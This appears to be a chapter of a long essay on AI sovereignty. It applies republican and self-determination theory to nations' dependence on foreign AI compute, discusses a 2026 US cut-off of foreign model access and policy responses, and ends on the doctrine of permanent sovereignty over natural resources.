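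The ambiguity does harm when a government describes its problem using one sense of sovereignty and buys a solution that fits another. Suppose officials worry that the US government could switch off the models their tax office uses, which is a concern about Westphalian sovereignty. They buy a "sovereign cloud" that keeps all data inside the country, which gives them control over what crosses the border. If an American company runs that cloud, the US government can still switch it off, so the purchase improves privacy but doesn't reduce the risk the officials were worried about.

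Sellers have little reason to correct the mistake. Yew and colleagues warn that companies offering sovereign clouds, models and "AI factories" can define sovereignty on their own terms. They compare these deals to the twentieth-century concessions that gave foreign oil companies exclusive rights to land in the Middle East. They acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect, because the oil companies came for a resource the host country already had, whereas AI companies present themselves as bringing the resource with them.

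### Non-interference and non-domination

Young distinguishes two conceptions of self-determination. On the non-interference conception, a people is self-determining if it has sole authority over some sphere and outsiders stay out of its decisions there. Most governments talk about self-determination this way. The advantages are that anyone can check whether a foreign power has overruled a parliament, and that the rule protects weak states from strong ones, even well-meaning ones. In *Self-Determination and the Value of Nationality*, Maguire (2024) gives this conception a philosophical basis, arguing that members of a nation have an intrinsically valuable relationship, that people in such relationships are owed respect for their autonomy, and that co-nationals therefore have a presumptive claim against interference in their collective affairs.

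Young objects that a people can be free of interference and still not control its own affairs. The United States rarely meddles in Mexico's internal politics, but it limits what Mexican governments can do because the two economies are entangled and the American one is much stronger. Non-interference also leaves people unprotected from oppression by their own government or by a majority at home, because it requires outsiders to keep away.

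On the non-domination conception, a people must also be free of others' unchecked power to interfere. The idea comes from the republican tradition in political thought, which took the Roman slave as its model of unfreedom. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton 2025) retells the tradition's standard example, a slave whose kindly master never interferes but could at any moment. Pettit, the leading modern republican, defines interference with another's choice as removing an option, replacing it with a worse one (by attaching a penalty, for instance), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening any of these. On his definition, one agent dominates another if it has the power to interfere more or less at will, whether or not it ever does. An employer who could sack a worker for speaking out dominates that worker at election time, even if the employer lets everybody say what they like.

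Republicans extend the ideal of non-domination from persons to peoples. Pettit, in *The globalized republican ideal* (2016), argues for a world in which no people is dominated by another state, an international agency or a multinational company. Laborde and Ronzoni, in *What is a Free State?*, ask how far globalisation undermines the freedom of states, and argue that non-domination explains better than rival theories how injustice within states is connected to injustice between them. The historian Quentin Skinner, quoted in Enroth's *On the Uses of Republican Theory*, defines a free state as one that acts on the general will of its citizens and does not depend on the will of anyone else. Many governments that complain of foreign dependence would not meet this definition even at home, because they do not act on the general will of their citizens.

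### The benevolent supplier

Suppose a foreign state supplies all the compute a country wants, at a fair price. It has never cut the supply, attached a condition or commented on the country's politics. But it could cut the supply tomorrow, because no law or contract forbids it and no rival supplier could replace the lost compute.

By the non-interference standard, the country is fully self-determining, because its parliament can pass the laws it chooses and nobody overrules them. Even a cut-off might not change that, since a seller who stops selling does not exercise authority over the country's territory.

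By the non-domination standard, the supplier already dominates the country, because it can penalize the country's own decisions whenever it likes. It could announce tomorrow, for example, that supply will continue only if the country repeals a tax. That would attach a heavy penalty to a choice that belonged to the country's parliament, and Pettit counts penalties of this kind as interference. Simply refusing to sell is not always interference, or every shopkeeper would dominate every customer. Whether a cut-off would itself be interference may depend on whether the country had a right to the compute, which is a question about resource rights.

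Domination therefore depends on how much harm a cut-off would do and on what restrains the supplier, not on whether the supplier is foreign. Pettit considers people secure enough if they can look others in the eye without good reason for fear or deference, even if their protection is not absolute. Social pressure sometimes achieves that without any law. A state might get similar security from a second supplier, or from making something the supplier badly needs.

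Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, philosophers who defend the non-interference view, reply that a master reduces a slave's freedom by making interference likely, so a master who would never interfere reduces that freedom only slightly. On their view, the country should estimate the odds of a cut-off and prepare accordingly, as it would for an earthquake. Pettit accepts that the odds matter but holds that being in another's power is a separate ground for complaint, however small the odds are.

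In the thought experiment, the supplier may never have interfered only because the country was careful not to give it cause, so its clean record proves less than it seems to. Hamilton notes that a slave adjusts to the master's wishes without being told. Similarly, a government that drops a tax on digital services before anyone in the supplier's capital has mentioned it has lost some control over taxation, even though no list of foreign interventions would include the loss. Carter and Kramer can account for this case too, since the government evidently thought a penalty likely. The remaining disagreement is about a supplier that would never interfere, whatever the country did. Governments seldom meet such a supplier, because a friendly state's officials can be out of office in a few years. A government planning a decade ahead therefore benefits more from checks on the supplier's power than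 from evidence of its goodwill.

Niko Kolodny, another political philosopher, raises a broader objection, accusing republicans of "possibilism", the view that the mere possibility of interference is enough for domination. On that view no country could ever escape domination, because any group of states could in principle band together and impose an embargo. Pettit answers by distinguishing what an existing agent can do from what an agent could do if it came into being. The benevolent supplier exists and can act now. If the country bought instead from twelve firms in six states, they might one day form a cartel. That risk would be worth watching, but no one would hold the power to interfere until the cartel formed. This answers Kolodny and gives a principled reason to spread purchases, even among suppliers who are individually less friendly.

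Pettit adds that an agent must know about its power to have it. Events in 2026 cast doubt on that condition. Export law had not traditionally covered remote use of a model, and it is unclear whether anyone in Washington had realised before that summer that a single letter could shut a model down worldwide. If nobody had, then on Pettit's account the US government did not dominate Claude's foreign users in this way until an official thought of it. Yet those users were about as exposed in May as in July. The awareness condition may help decide whom to blame, but a government assessing its own position should ignore it.

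Young would find more wrong with the benevolent supplier than Pettit does. For Young, a stronger party can dominate just by setting the conditions in which a weaker one has to act, and a compute supplier sets such conditions whenever it changes its prices or decides which models to offer. But large trading partners do this all the time, so on Young's account nearly every small state is already dominated and compute is only one more example. Pettit's narrower definition better identifies what is special about a supplier that can stop a country's hospitals from working.

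Young's remedy, however, is the more practical. It starts from a presumption of non-interference. Peoples whose actions affect one another should also have common institutions where they meet as equals, and anyone adversely affected can demand to negotiate. Weaker members should get material support to take part. In June 2026 allied governments had no such forum, and learned of the cut-off when the models stopped responding. A joint body with a say over future cut-offs would largely address Young's complaint, even if no chips were moved.

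### What the governed have at stake

None of this explains why it matters to people who governs them, if they are governed well. Stilz addresses this by asking why decolonisation was right. If colonial rule was wrong only because it was bad government, a colonial power that protected everyone's basic rights would have done nothing wrong. If it was wrong because its subjects had no vote, the colonial power could have fixed that by giving them one.

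Stilz tests the second answer with an imaginary case. In 2011, instead of supporting the Libyan revolution, France overthrows Qaddafi and annexes the country. It then governs justly and gives Libyans the same votes and rights as other French citizens. The annexation still seems wrong, because Libyans may prefer a political community of their own. Ireland and Algeria are near parallels from history. Ireland elected members to the British Parliament throughout the nineteenth century, and France extended full citizenship to adult Algerians in the 1950s, yet most people now think both countries were right to leave.

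Stilz concludes that people have an interest in being "makers" of their institutions as well as "takers" who benefit from them. For example, if a dean overruled a university department's choice of a new colleague, even members who preferred the dean's candidate would feel insulted. On this account, a state has a claim to rule when it protects basic rights and most citizens freely affirm their part in it.

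The benevolent supplier fares better by this standard than by Pettit's. It does not govern anyone, and citizens who run their courts and schools on rented machines still make the rules those institutions follow. The makers' interest is threatened when the supplier's choices become part of the institutions, for example if a benefits office uses a foreign model to decide claims and the developer has settled how it weighs one applicant's need against another's. Guaranteed access would not prevent this, because the government could still be handing over decisions that its citizens thought were theirs.

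The Oxford political theorist David Miller objects that theories of this type do not identify who the people are. If culture identifies them, the theory is a form of nationalism, which Stilz rejects. If their own affirmation does, the theory becomes voluntarism, in which a regime's authority depends on whether its subjects endorse it. Stilz's use of Hawaii shows why the definition matters. American planters overthrew the Hawaiian monarchy in 1893, and Stilz thinks the later vote for statehood, with 93 per cent in favour, removed any reason to restore independence. But Native Hawaiians were by then a minority in the islands, so the result shows that the residents affirmed American rule, not whether the conquered people did.

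### State control and popular control

Talk of what "a country" has at stake treats a government and the people it rules as one. Roberts (2024), in *Digital sovereignty and artificial intelligence*, argues that most writing on digital sovereignty makes this kind of mistake by calling whoever has control sovereign. Sovereignty traditionally means authority, or legitimate control, so whoever has control without legitimacy is at most a "quasi-sovereign". Roberts argues that control over a technology is legitimate only if those affected consent to it. They can consent through input, such as votes and means of holding decision-makers to account, or through output, where the control demonstrably serves public needs.

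The argument is partly about the meaning of "sovereign". In Krasner's domestic sense, a dictator who controls the country is sovereign whether or not anybody consented, and people are free to use the term that way. Roberts's substantive point, that holding power over a technology does not give anyone a right to it, holds under either usage. A more serious weakness is that Roberts allows that authoritarian governments could rest their claim on good results, while admitting that results are hard to measure and open to manipulation. Under Stilz's stricter test, approval counts only where people are free to form and express dissenting views. This does not require full democracy, but it rules out approval given from fear.

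Iran's national AI platform shows how far a national system can be from popular control. The government announced it in March 2025, and a senior scientist on the project said it would work even if the country were completely cut off from the global internet. Just Security's *Human Rights at Risk in the Sprint Toward AI Sovereignty* says the platform could be a response to sanctions, or part of a long effort to cut Iranians off from the global internet, as the authorities did during the protests that began in January 2026. Both could be true, because a system that works without the global internet also makes it easier for a government to disconnect its own citizens. Censorship can also be built into the models. In a test by the research lab Gazzetta, the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek had more information about labour organising in China than ChatGPT or Gemini did, but censored more of it.

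People have a claim against a foreign power that controls their country's compute, even if their own government has no right to speak for them. Pettit has held that only states that represent their people can claim freedom from outside domination. *The Domination of States* (2016) challenges that restriction, with good reason. A foreign power that can switch off a dictatorship's machines also has power over its hospital patients, who are even less able to resist than the dictator.

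In Canada, a democracy, the federal government and Indigenous nations make competing claims to sovereignty. The federal Sovereign AI Compute Strategy presents domestic infrastructure as the way to keep the country competitive and independent. According to Yew and colleagues, Indigenous nations have since 1998 asserted their own principles of ownership, control, access and possession over their data, against the federal government's claims. Moving a First Nation's health records from an American cloud to a federal cluster would advance the federal strategy, but it would not advance the First Nation's claim unless the nation could also decide who uses the records and for what.

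Young proposes treating Indigenous peoples as the normal case of self-determination, since most peoples live mixed with others and cannot separate themselves. Their claims include land, resources and often public money to run their own institutions. Young argues that a people can take subsidies and still govern itself, because a people without means cannot exercise its rights. Indigenous peoples are unlikely to own frontier clusters soon, and they have more to gain from authority over their data, a say in whether data centres are built on their land, and a reserved share of public compute. A national programme could provide all three, but would not necessarily provide any.

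Democracies also give up control to private companies. In 2020 several governments wanted phone apps that would trace Covid infections through central databases. Apple and Google, whose software ran the phones, offered a decentralised system that did not allow such databases. Britain and Germany eventually accepted the companies' terms, while France refused and built its own app. The decentralised system protected privacy better, and many citizens may have preferred it, but voters had not chosen Apple and Google to make that decision.

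Frontier compute raises the same problem on a larger scale, above all in the United States, where a few companies own most of it. The thought experiment gives much the same result if a domestic company replaces the benevolent foreign state. Roberts finds that the big technology companies have questionable output legitimacy and little input legitimacy, since users who accept their terms often have no real alternative. But a democracy has legal authority over its own companies and can create the missing checks, though it does not always do so democratically. The June order showed that the US government could stop a model within hours, but the commerce secretary acted by letter, on doubtful authority and without a vote in Congress.

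Sovereignty programmes can also fail to give citizens control over AI. *Who Can Change Course?* (Tran, 2026) cites Daniel Mügge's finding that European talk of AI sovereignty generally gives more weight to legal independence and competitiveness than to citizens' own control. Replacing an American supplier with a European one may help European firms without giving anyone else more control.

Those who favour state control reply that a people can act only through an agent, and that its state is the best one available. States can tax, legislate and enforce laws, and many have courts and elections through which citizens can correct them. Foreign governments owe those citizens nothing, and companies answer to their owners. *Free states for free citizens!?* discusses republican internationalists who go further and treat the state as the only setting in which citizens can be free. Roberts rejects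 the idea that states are the only digital sovereigns but still ranks them first among equals.

This comparison is convincing for a working democracy, because its voters have a better chance of influencing their own ministry than a company's board or a foreign commerce department. Iran's government may still shield its people from outsiders, but that alone does not entitle it to claim that it acts for them. A First Nation needs its own institutions to represent its members in dealings with the Canadian federal government, because it is bargaining with that government.

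Even a democratic state may have authority it cannot use. Tran asks whether evidence of a mistake reaches somebody with the power to correct it, and whether a workable alternative still exists by then. A state can keep full legal jurisdiction over a service and still have no workable alternative, because leaving the provider would mean rewriting applications, moving huge datasets and retraining staff while the service kept running. Voters might then be unable to change the supplier even by electing a new government.

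## The argument that self-determination requires national control

If voters can elect a new government but still depend on the same AI supplier, one remedy is for the state to control the compute. The argument for this has four premises.

1. A people governs itself only if no outsider has unchecked power over how it makes and carries out its laws and core public functions.
2. Frontier AI is becoming necessary to those functions.
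3. Whoever controls the compute can withdraw or shape that AI at will.
4. Only national control removes this power.

If all four are true, a people can keep governing itself only if its own state controls frontier compute. Politicians seldom go through every step. *Build out artificial intelligence here or 'rent' from neighbours, AI minister says* (Reynolds, 2026) reports that Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, warned in September 2026 that a country that fails to build AI at home will have to "rent" it. *Council for Science and Technology urges UK AI sovereignty plan* (Daws, 2026) reports that a month later the British government's science advisers said the country risked becoming a high-value AI customer. Both warnings assume that renting is a threat, but a tenant with a long lease and a court to enforce it is fairly secure, so the terms matter as much as the renting.

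### Power that nobody checks

The first premise is the republican ideal of non-domination applied to peoples, which Pettit holds as a theory. Hamilton argues that AI calls for a new application of this ideal. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, holds a similar ideal as policy. In *Prime Minister Carney launches Canada’s new national artificial intelligence strategy* (4 June 2026), he promised that Canadians would be "masters in our own house" and complained that Canada lacked "the leverage to push back or the ability to control". Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) describes the danger as keeping formal sovereignty while losing practical control over the systems a society depends on.

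The obvious objection is that every state depends on others for energy, money and defence. Belgium imports its gas, but nobody thinks this stops Belgians from governing themselves. If renting AI from abroad is incompatible with self-government, then imported gas, dollar payments and American fighter jets seem to be too, and hardly any state would count as self-governing.

Defenders can reply that the premise concerns unchecked power, and that most of the older dependencies come with checks. Members of the International Energy Agency that import oil must hold stocks worth at least 90 days of net imports, and they can buy from many sellers. When Russia cut gas supplies to Europe in 2022, European states paid high prices but found other suppliers. Governments do worry about dependencies with weak checks. Carney listed financial payments and supply chains beside AI as forms of integration that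 others could use as weapons. In *The Dangers of AI Sovereignty*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, Frazier (2025) notes that Canada and others became wary of buying F-35 jets that Americans would maintain. So the premise doesn't single out compute unfairly, since it also applies to some older dependencies.

Compute still differs from gas in a few ways. A country can stockpile gas, but it can't stockpile a closed model's future answers. Only a few companies sell the best models, and most of them answer to one government. Unlike gas, AI can also take part in government decisions. *Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, a Tony Blair Institute paper by Song, Tsukioka and colleagues (2026), points out that an algorithm in public administration can determine who receives a service, when they receive it and where officials direct enforcement.

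The storage problem disappears once a state holds the weights. Running a model doesn't use it up the way burning fuel does, so a state with a copy and enough chips has a better reserve than any oil importer. The special vulnerability applies to closed models hosted by someone else, and for those the premise gives a government good reason to worry.

### How much government needs the frontier

Song and colleagues call AI "foundational governing infrastructure". In a foreword to their paper, Tony Blair writes that failing to use the best systems is one of the greatest threats to sovereignty. Liz Kendall, the British technology secretary, compared AI with navies, railways and power grids in a speech in April 2026, according to the UK government's *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI*. The brokerage Bernstein called AI "the next fighter jet", as quoted in IANS's *India must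 build foundational AI models to avoid foreign dependence* (2026).

Government does not yet depend on AI to that extent. Canada governs itself even though, according to Carney, only 12 per cent of its businesses use AI. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026), a note otherwise full of alarm, concedes in a footnote that the most advanced models do not necessarily bring large productivity gains yet. But the premise is a forecast, and it is reasonable because agencies that have reorganised their work around software rarely go back, and many governments plan to reorganise theirs around AI.

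It is less clear that they need the *newest* AI. Much public work, such as translating letters, summarising case files or checking tax forms, has a fixed standard, and once an open-weight model meets it, a better one adds little. Brookings notes that near-frontier Chinese open-weight models are available at very low marginal cost, which weakens the commercial case for building another general-purpose model. A ministry using one of these models, some months behind the frontier, would hardly be less self-governing than one using the latest release.

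This answer fails wherever a state has an opponent. A model that finds software flaws protects a ministry only if it finds them before the attackers' model does, so a defender whose model is some months behind may be badly exposed. The French AI and Digital Council calls Europe's reliance on foreign models a "first-order vulnerability" when Europe can lose access to cybersecurity models such as Mythos. Intelligence work and military planning are competitive in the same way. These are a small part of government work, but they include functions no state can neglect.

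Bernstein's warning that Indian firms could end up "one or two generations" behind is about commercial competition, not self-determination. A country with weaker software companies is poorer than it might have been, but its parliament still makes its laws.

A state that relies on open-weight models also depends on developers continuing to publish them. The French AI and Digital Council sees growing distrust of such models in Washington and cites a bill in Congress that could limit the sharing of weights. If publication stopped, the state would keep the models it had but fall behind in the contests with opponents, where falling behind would do it the most harm.

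### Whether suppliers can withdraw AI at will

Governments feared losing access to foreign AI well before 2026. Chavez (2024), in *Sovereign AI in a Hybrid World*, found that a Japanese project to train a language model on the Fugaku supercomputer aimed to avoid reliance on foreign technology. Australia's national science agency had warned that foreign models might be "made too costly, inaccessible or abruptly changed in some way". Carney spoke of AI being "weaponised against us" eight days before the US order of 12 June.

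After the order, the French AI and Digital Council wrote that the "kill switch" had gone from a threat people talked about to a reality. It cited two precedents: Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela in October 2019 following an executive order by President Trump, and Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court whom the United States has sanctioned since 2025, no longer has access to American digital services.

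Sceptics answer that law, contracts and the supplier's own losses are all obstacles to a cut-off. The law was little obstacle in June, when the company complied before it objected. Contracts are not much stronger. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?*, recommend contractual safeguards against dependence on cloud companies but say these have limits under geopolitical stress.

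The supplier's losses are a more serious restraint. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (February 2026) that more than three-quarters of the billion people using leading American AI platforms live outside the United States. American companies probably could not earn back what they are spending on data centres without those customers. Brookings points out that the American industry also depends on Europe, Japan and South Korea for lithography machines, wafers and high-bandwidth memory.

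But the companies would bear most of those losses, while officials make the decision. The losses also grow with the size of the cut-off. Shutting out all of Europe would be ruinous for American firms, but shutting out Venezuela, or one judge in The Hague, costs them almost nothing. Most countries also have no lithography machines to withhold in return. "At will" is therefore an exaggeration for the European Union but close to the truth for a small state with little to bargain with. Even the French AI and Digital Council thinks a large or lasting cut-off of ordinary services, such as office software and cloud hosting, is unlikely.

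### Whether only national control will do

Yew and colleagues read Canada's compute strategy as coming close to this premise. Bernstein likewise says that India's AI future cannot rest on "borrowed models". The French AI and Digital Council says that hosting American services on French soil gives no protection, and it wants France and Europe to build their own frontier research. It seeks more capability than Canada does but is less strict about ownership. The Council proposes that European states pool their compute, which would be shared control. A frontier laboratory in Paris would still be a foreign supplier to Portugal, although it would be subject to European courts.

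Most governments that accept the rest of the argument do not accept this premise. Carney's order of preference is for Canada to build what it can, work with allies on what it can't, and buy from abroad only after that. According to the UK government, Kendall said that AI sovereignty "is not about isolationism" and that Britain should be so useful in a few technologies that others could never exclude it.

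Self-determination gives a people grounds to object to unchecked power, but national control is only one remedy. A second supplier, a stored copy of the weights or the ability to retaliate can check that power without removing it. *Sovereign AI* (2025) treats sovereignty as choosing which components to control and which dependencies to accept. The World Economic Forum's *What does it take to build a competitive sovereign AI ecosystem?* (2026) holds that managing the risks of dependency works better than building every layer from scratch.

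Tanner and colleagues call this approach "managed interdependence". For each layer of the supply chain, from minerals to applications, a government asks whether a disruption there would hold up everything else, and whether it could improve its position within three to five years. It then asks whether real alternative suppliers exist and, if they don't, whether contracts or technical design could reduce the exposure. The two think tanks behind the report, Brookings and the Centre for European Policy Studies, receive funding from Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, which gain if countries keep buying from abroad. Readers can still check the report's main factual claim for themselves, that a handful of firms and countries dominate advanced chipmaking.

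National control may not remove outsiders' power. Noetra, a Japanese venture with 44 investors, is building models for robots and factories on a planned cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia chips, which Brookings describes as still exposed to US jurisdiction. Outsiders can also influence a model they don't control. In 2023, Taiwan's national academy released its own language model, which gave the date of National Day as 1 October, China's national day rather than Taiwan's. According to Chavez, the developers blamed hallucination and unexpected uses, and Chinese training data probably made the problem worse. Tanner and colleagues rank the United States first in every layer of the supply chain except physical inputs such as minerals, so no state has national control if that means control of every layer.

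Defenders have a good reply, which is that a cluster's owner would run short of parts and new chips only gradually, while the customer of a hosted model can lose it in an afternoon. They can add that many alternatives to ownership depend on the supplier keeping its word. *Three administration theories of AI sovereignty*, from the newsletter Consensus Drift, proposes that the United States assure partners of continued access without binding itself to supply a country that becomes an adversary. Washington would presumably decide which countries those were. *Sovereign AI* cites the German jurist Carl Schmitt, who defined the sovereign as whoever decides when the rules no longer apply. By that standard, a guarantee with such an exception leaves the supplier in charge.

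This reply works against promises, but not against a copy of the weights on local machines or a rival supplier, because neither depends on a promise. The claim that only national control is enough is therefore false as it stands. The argument still supports a more modest claim, that a state shouldn't rely on a promise alone for services that must not be interrupted.

### Training, running or access

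The claim that self-determination requires national control may mean that a state must be able to train frontier models, that it must be able to run models at home, or only that it must have some assured access to AI, wherever the machines are. Evidence for one of these often gives little support to another. The June order, for example, is a reason to want a model that nobody can switch off, but a state could download such a model instead of training it at home.

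| A state must... | Its need for AI | The supplier's power | Whether anything short of national control is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| be able to train frontier models | It needs the newest models | Foreign developers can withhold the weights as well as the service | No, and national training would itself be free of outsiders' power |
| be able to run models at home | It needs AI, but older models will often do | Foreign operators can cut off a service in use | Not for services that must never stop |
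| have some assured access | It needs AI of some kind | Foreign suppliers can cut off access, and too little restrains them now | Yes, if the check is strong enough |

The case for assured access to AI is the best supported. It follows from the premises that unchecked power is wrong, that the need for AI is growing and that suppliers can withdraw it. It does not depend on the claim that only national control is enough. It also doesn't settle what would make access secure enough, which could be a treaty, several suppliers or something else.

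The case for running models at home also depends on the claim that some services are too important to rely on outside promises. That seems right for hospitals, emergency services and the police, where an outage of even a few days would do serious harm. Song and colleagues take roughly this position. They consider frontier-scale capability at home neither feasible nor necessary for most countries, but want enough domestic compute for critical services and reliable access to frontier models from abroad. A state that followed this approach would still depend on others for the model weights.

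Cyber defence gives a state a reason to want the newest models, but it could meet that need with access to models trained elsewhere. A defender of national training capacity must therefore also show that nobody will supply that access on acceptable terms, which may become true but isn't yet. They must then show that outsiders would have no power over the state's own training, which won't be the case if every chip comes from Nvidia.

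If self-determination required independent frontier training capacity, nearly every people would lack self-determination, because only two countries have anything like that capacity. A defender could accept this, since most peoples also lacked self-determination in the colonial era. But Portugal can't become a frontier AI power by deciding to, whereas colonies could become independent. Even if the reasoning is good, the conclusion gives most countries no guidance.

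### Helberg on copying last year's technology

The most direct attack on national AI programmes is *The Digital Sovereignty Trap*, by Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs. He published it on 23 June 2026, while the Commerce Department was still blocking foreigners from Anthropic's newest models. Helberg objects to a vision he attributes to the United Nations, in which every country has an "irreducible minimum" of its own computers, data and models.

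Helberg's argument starts from a Silicon Valley view of business, in which competition drives the profits of companies that copy existing products towards zero, while a company that makes something new has no competitors, at least for a while, and keeps the gains. He argues that the same applies to states. If forty governments each fund a national cloud and a national model, they will all do the same thing in markets too small to support even one of them. They will become "subscale clones", each rebuilding last year's breakthrough while American firms work on the next one. In his view, a nation is digitally sovereign when it can help create what doesn't exist yet, which he calls "innovation sovereignty".

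Helberg offers the United States as a precedent. It had no national champion to make the core equipment for 5G phone networks, so American companies bought from trusted allies and concentrated on the cloud services and software that run on them. Helberg wants other countries to do the same through Pax Silica, a US-led coalition on AI supply chains that he designed. One partner contributes compute, and others contribute minerals, talent or capital. Each country would keep its own "learning loop", meaning the knowledge its firms and institutions build up by using the shared technology.

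This is largely right as a warning against national frontier training. A government that spends years building a cluster and a model for a small market will probably finish with something that others have overtaken. South Korea, one of the more successful challengers, produced eight notable models in 2025, compared with 59 from the United States and 35 from China, according to Korean science ministry figures cited by Brookings.

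Profit is the wrong test for much of the rest, however. Consensus Drift argues that governments build infrastructure they may never run at a profit because they want continuity, bargaining power, legal control and a fallback. A state doesn't expect to make money from its emergency grain store. In a crisis, last year's model may suit a tax office well if it runs on machines that nobody abroad can switch off. The objection that national projects copy old technology therefore greatly weakens the case for training frontier models but barely affects the case for running models at home.

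The 5G precedent also gives Helberg's argument less support than it needs. American phone companies bought and kept their equipment, whereas foreign users of a closed model never possess the model. The equipment suppliers were mostly Nordic firms, whose governments were in no position to coerce the United States. The US government kept the Chinese company Huawei out of American networks, so it clearly thought a supplier's identity mattered.

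Bernstein advises India to build its own models so that it doesn't fall behind, whereas Helberg thinks countries that build their own will fall behind. Both can be right, because a country that rents gets better technology than it could build but can lose access if the supplier cuts it off. Which option is better depends on how likely a cut-off is and how much harm it would do, and Helberg's essay addresses neither.

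His dealings with Europe make that omission harder to overlook. Nextgov's *State official to EU* (2026) reports that in April Helberg attacked the European Union's technology regulation for discouraging collaboration with the United States. The headline summarizes his message as a choice between working with the United States on tech policy and "fall[ing] behind a generation". He may have been predicting that heavy rules would drive investors away, but his government can restrict the exports in question, so a European legislator could reasonably hear a threat. The terms of Pax Silica may also be restrictive. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter, which Reuters reported in August, telling countries that they could not combine the coalition's declaration with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with Washington's. Reuters could not establish whether the department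 would send it.

### Kratsios's offer of American technology

Kratsios had taken a friendlier line at the summit in New Delhi. He accepted sovereignty as a goal, called strategic autonomy "a necessity for independent nations", and rejected global governance of AI partly because international efforts could mean "a sacrifice of national self-determination". But he thought complete self-sufficiency was unrealistic for any country. In his view, a country is sovereign in AI when it owns "best-in-class technology" and uses it for its people's benefit, and he advised countries to adopt the best available technology at once while their own companies developed theirs.

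The United States would supply that technology through its American AI Exports Program. American companies would build large, independent infrastructure in the partner country ("They build it; it's yours"), and open-source models would let local developers adapt AI to their own languages. Encryption would help keep sensitive data inside the country and under its control. A National Champions Initiative would include the partner's own AI companies in the package. For poorer countries, Kratsios announced finance from several US agencies and a new World Bank fund, as well as a Tech Prosperity Corps that would send technical volunteers through the Peace Corps.

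This appears to offer countries the ability to run models at home, which would be a large improvement for many of them. A government that owned the machines, employed its own operators and held open weights would have most of what it needs to keep critical services going. The June order is not evidence against the offer, because it cut off closed models on Anthropic's servers, not open models on a customer's own machines. But "it's yours" could also describe a data centre that the partner owns and an American company runs, which the company could still shut down from headquarters.

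Kratsios also did not say whether the United States would keep supplying chips, updates and new models, or what would happen if it stopped. *Consensus Drift* notes the same omission in Helberg's essay and interprets the Commerce Department's action in June as implying a third, unstated theory of sovereignty, in which foreign access to frontier AI lasts as long as Washington allows it. Partners had doubts even before June. In *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft*, published the day the Indian summit opened, Chavez (2026) observed that Washington was offering AI sovereignty on its own terms while many countries were trying to depend less on the United States.

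### Whether strong sovereignty feeds an arms race

National control may harm countries collectively even if it benefits each one individually. Frazier defines *strong* AI sovereignty as having only domestic sources for data, compute, talent and energy, and *weak* AI sovereignty as letting trusted allies control part of that supply. He thinks that if many countries pursued strong sovereignty, they would set off an arms race and crowd out AI that serves the public.

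According to Frazier, once governments treat AI as a matter of national security, they direct its development through approved institutions with security clearances. Because chips and clusters cost so much, the money also goes to large state-backed bodies or companies with close ties to the military. Weapons and intelligence work then take priority over health care and climate science. Other states respond in kind and cooperation shrinks, which creates the hostility each government was preparing for. Publicly available research also suffers as staff and compute move into classified projects.

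Frazier describes a plausible mechanism but gives little evidence of how large its effect is. The examples, such as France's promotion of its AI company Mistral and Chinese state support for AI developers, show governments backing national companies, which they also do for ordinary economic reasons. Middle powers' programmes look fairly civilian so far. Carney's first AI "mission" puts C$200 million into health care. National programmes have not obviously hurt open models either. All seven government-backed model projects that Chavez listed in 2024, from Japan to the United Arab Emirates, were open or meant to be. However, governments may keep their military projects out of such lists.

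The objection also gives a small state little reason to hold back on its own. If Portugal gave up its AI programme, the United States and China would carry on, and Portugal would have less AI capacity. Only an agreement among many states, including the largest, could slow a race. Frazier traces much of the trend to the United States. Late in Joe Biden's presidency, it adopted a rule that sorted countries into three tiers and capped the chips most of them could buy. The Trump administration repealed the rule, but Frazier sees Trump's own policy as a further move towards keeping AI at home. He expects other governments to find dependence less and less tenable, and so concedes a good deal to the argument for national control.

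He concedes more in the two remedies he proposes. Under the first, states would keep full control of their AI supply but put a fixed share of their military AI budgets, perhaps 5 per cent, into independent endowments for public-interest work. Under the second, groups of states would share technology by default and have to justify withholding it, with inspections, and penalties for those that broke the rules. A supplier would then have to give reasons before cutting anyone off, which the United States did not have to do in June.

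An arms race could nonetheless damage the self-determination that national control is meant to protect. A people whose neighbours are all building military AI may be more exposed to coercion than it was when it bought AI from abroad, and each additional state that trains frontier models adds to the risk of an accident that harms people elsewhere. These dangers come mainly from competition in training and weapons. A hospital system that runs an open-weight model on local servers does not threaten other countries, so the arms-race objection, like Helberg's, barely weakens the case for running models at home.

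## Whether compute is like a natural resource that belongs to a people

In a Pax Silica text of December 2025, which Yew and colleagues quote, Helberg declared that the twentieth century ran on oil and steel and that "the 21st century runs on compute and the minerals that feed it". Under international law, the oil beneath a country is at the disposal of its people, who don't have to show that they need it. If compute were the same kind of thing, a people could claim it as its own, and how far governments depend on AI would matter much less. Helberg may not have wanted his comparison to support such a claim.

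### A right won from oil and mining companies

The legal doctrine of permanent sovereignty over natural resources lets each people, acting through its state, decide what happens to the resources on its territory and keep the proceeds. Diplomats developed it in the 1950s, when colonies were becoming independent but foreign companies still held many of their mines and wells. Iran nationalised the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company in 1951. In April 1952 Chile proposed that the right to self-determination should include permanent sovereignty over resources, according to the United Nations' *Permanent Sovereignty over Natural Resources*. Western governments resisted because they feared for their supplies of raw materials and their companies' investments, according to *Natural Resources, Collective Self-Determination, and Secession* (Dietrich 2018). The United States voted against a resolution that December,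 mainly because the resolution offered expropriated owners no compensation.

The General Assembly reached a compromise on 14 December 1962, when it adopted resolution 1803 by 87 votes to 2, with 12 abstentions. The official text, *United Nations General Assembly Resolution 1803 (XVII)* (1963), requires a state to use its resources for national development and its people's well-being. A state may set terms for foreign investors and nationalise their property on grounds of public utility, security or the national interest. But it must pay "appropriate compensation" and honour the investment agreements it freely made. Dietrich thinks these two protections won over the Western states, apart from France.

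Unlike Assembly resolutions, treaties bind states. The doctrine appears in Article 1 of both human rights covenants of 1966, directly after the clause that gives all peoples self-determination. Under Article 1, peoples may "freely dispose of their natural wealth and resources", and nobody may deprive a people of "its own means of subsistence".

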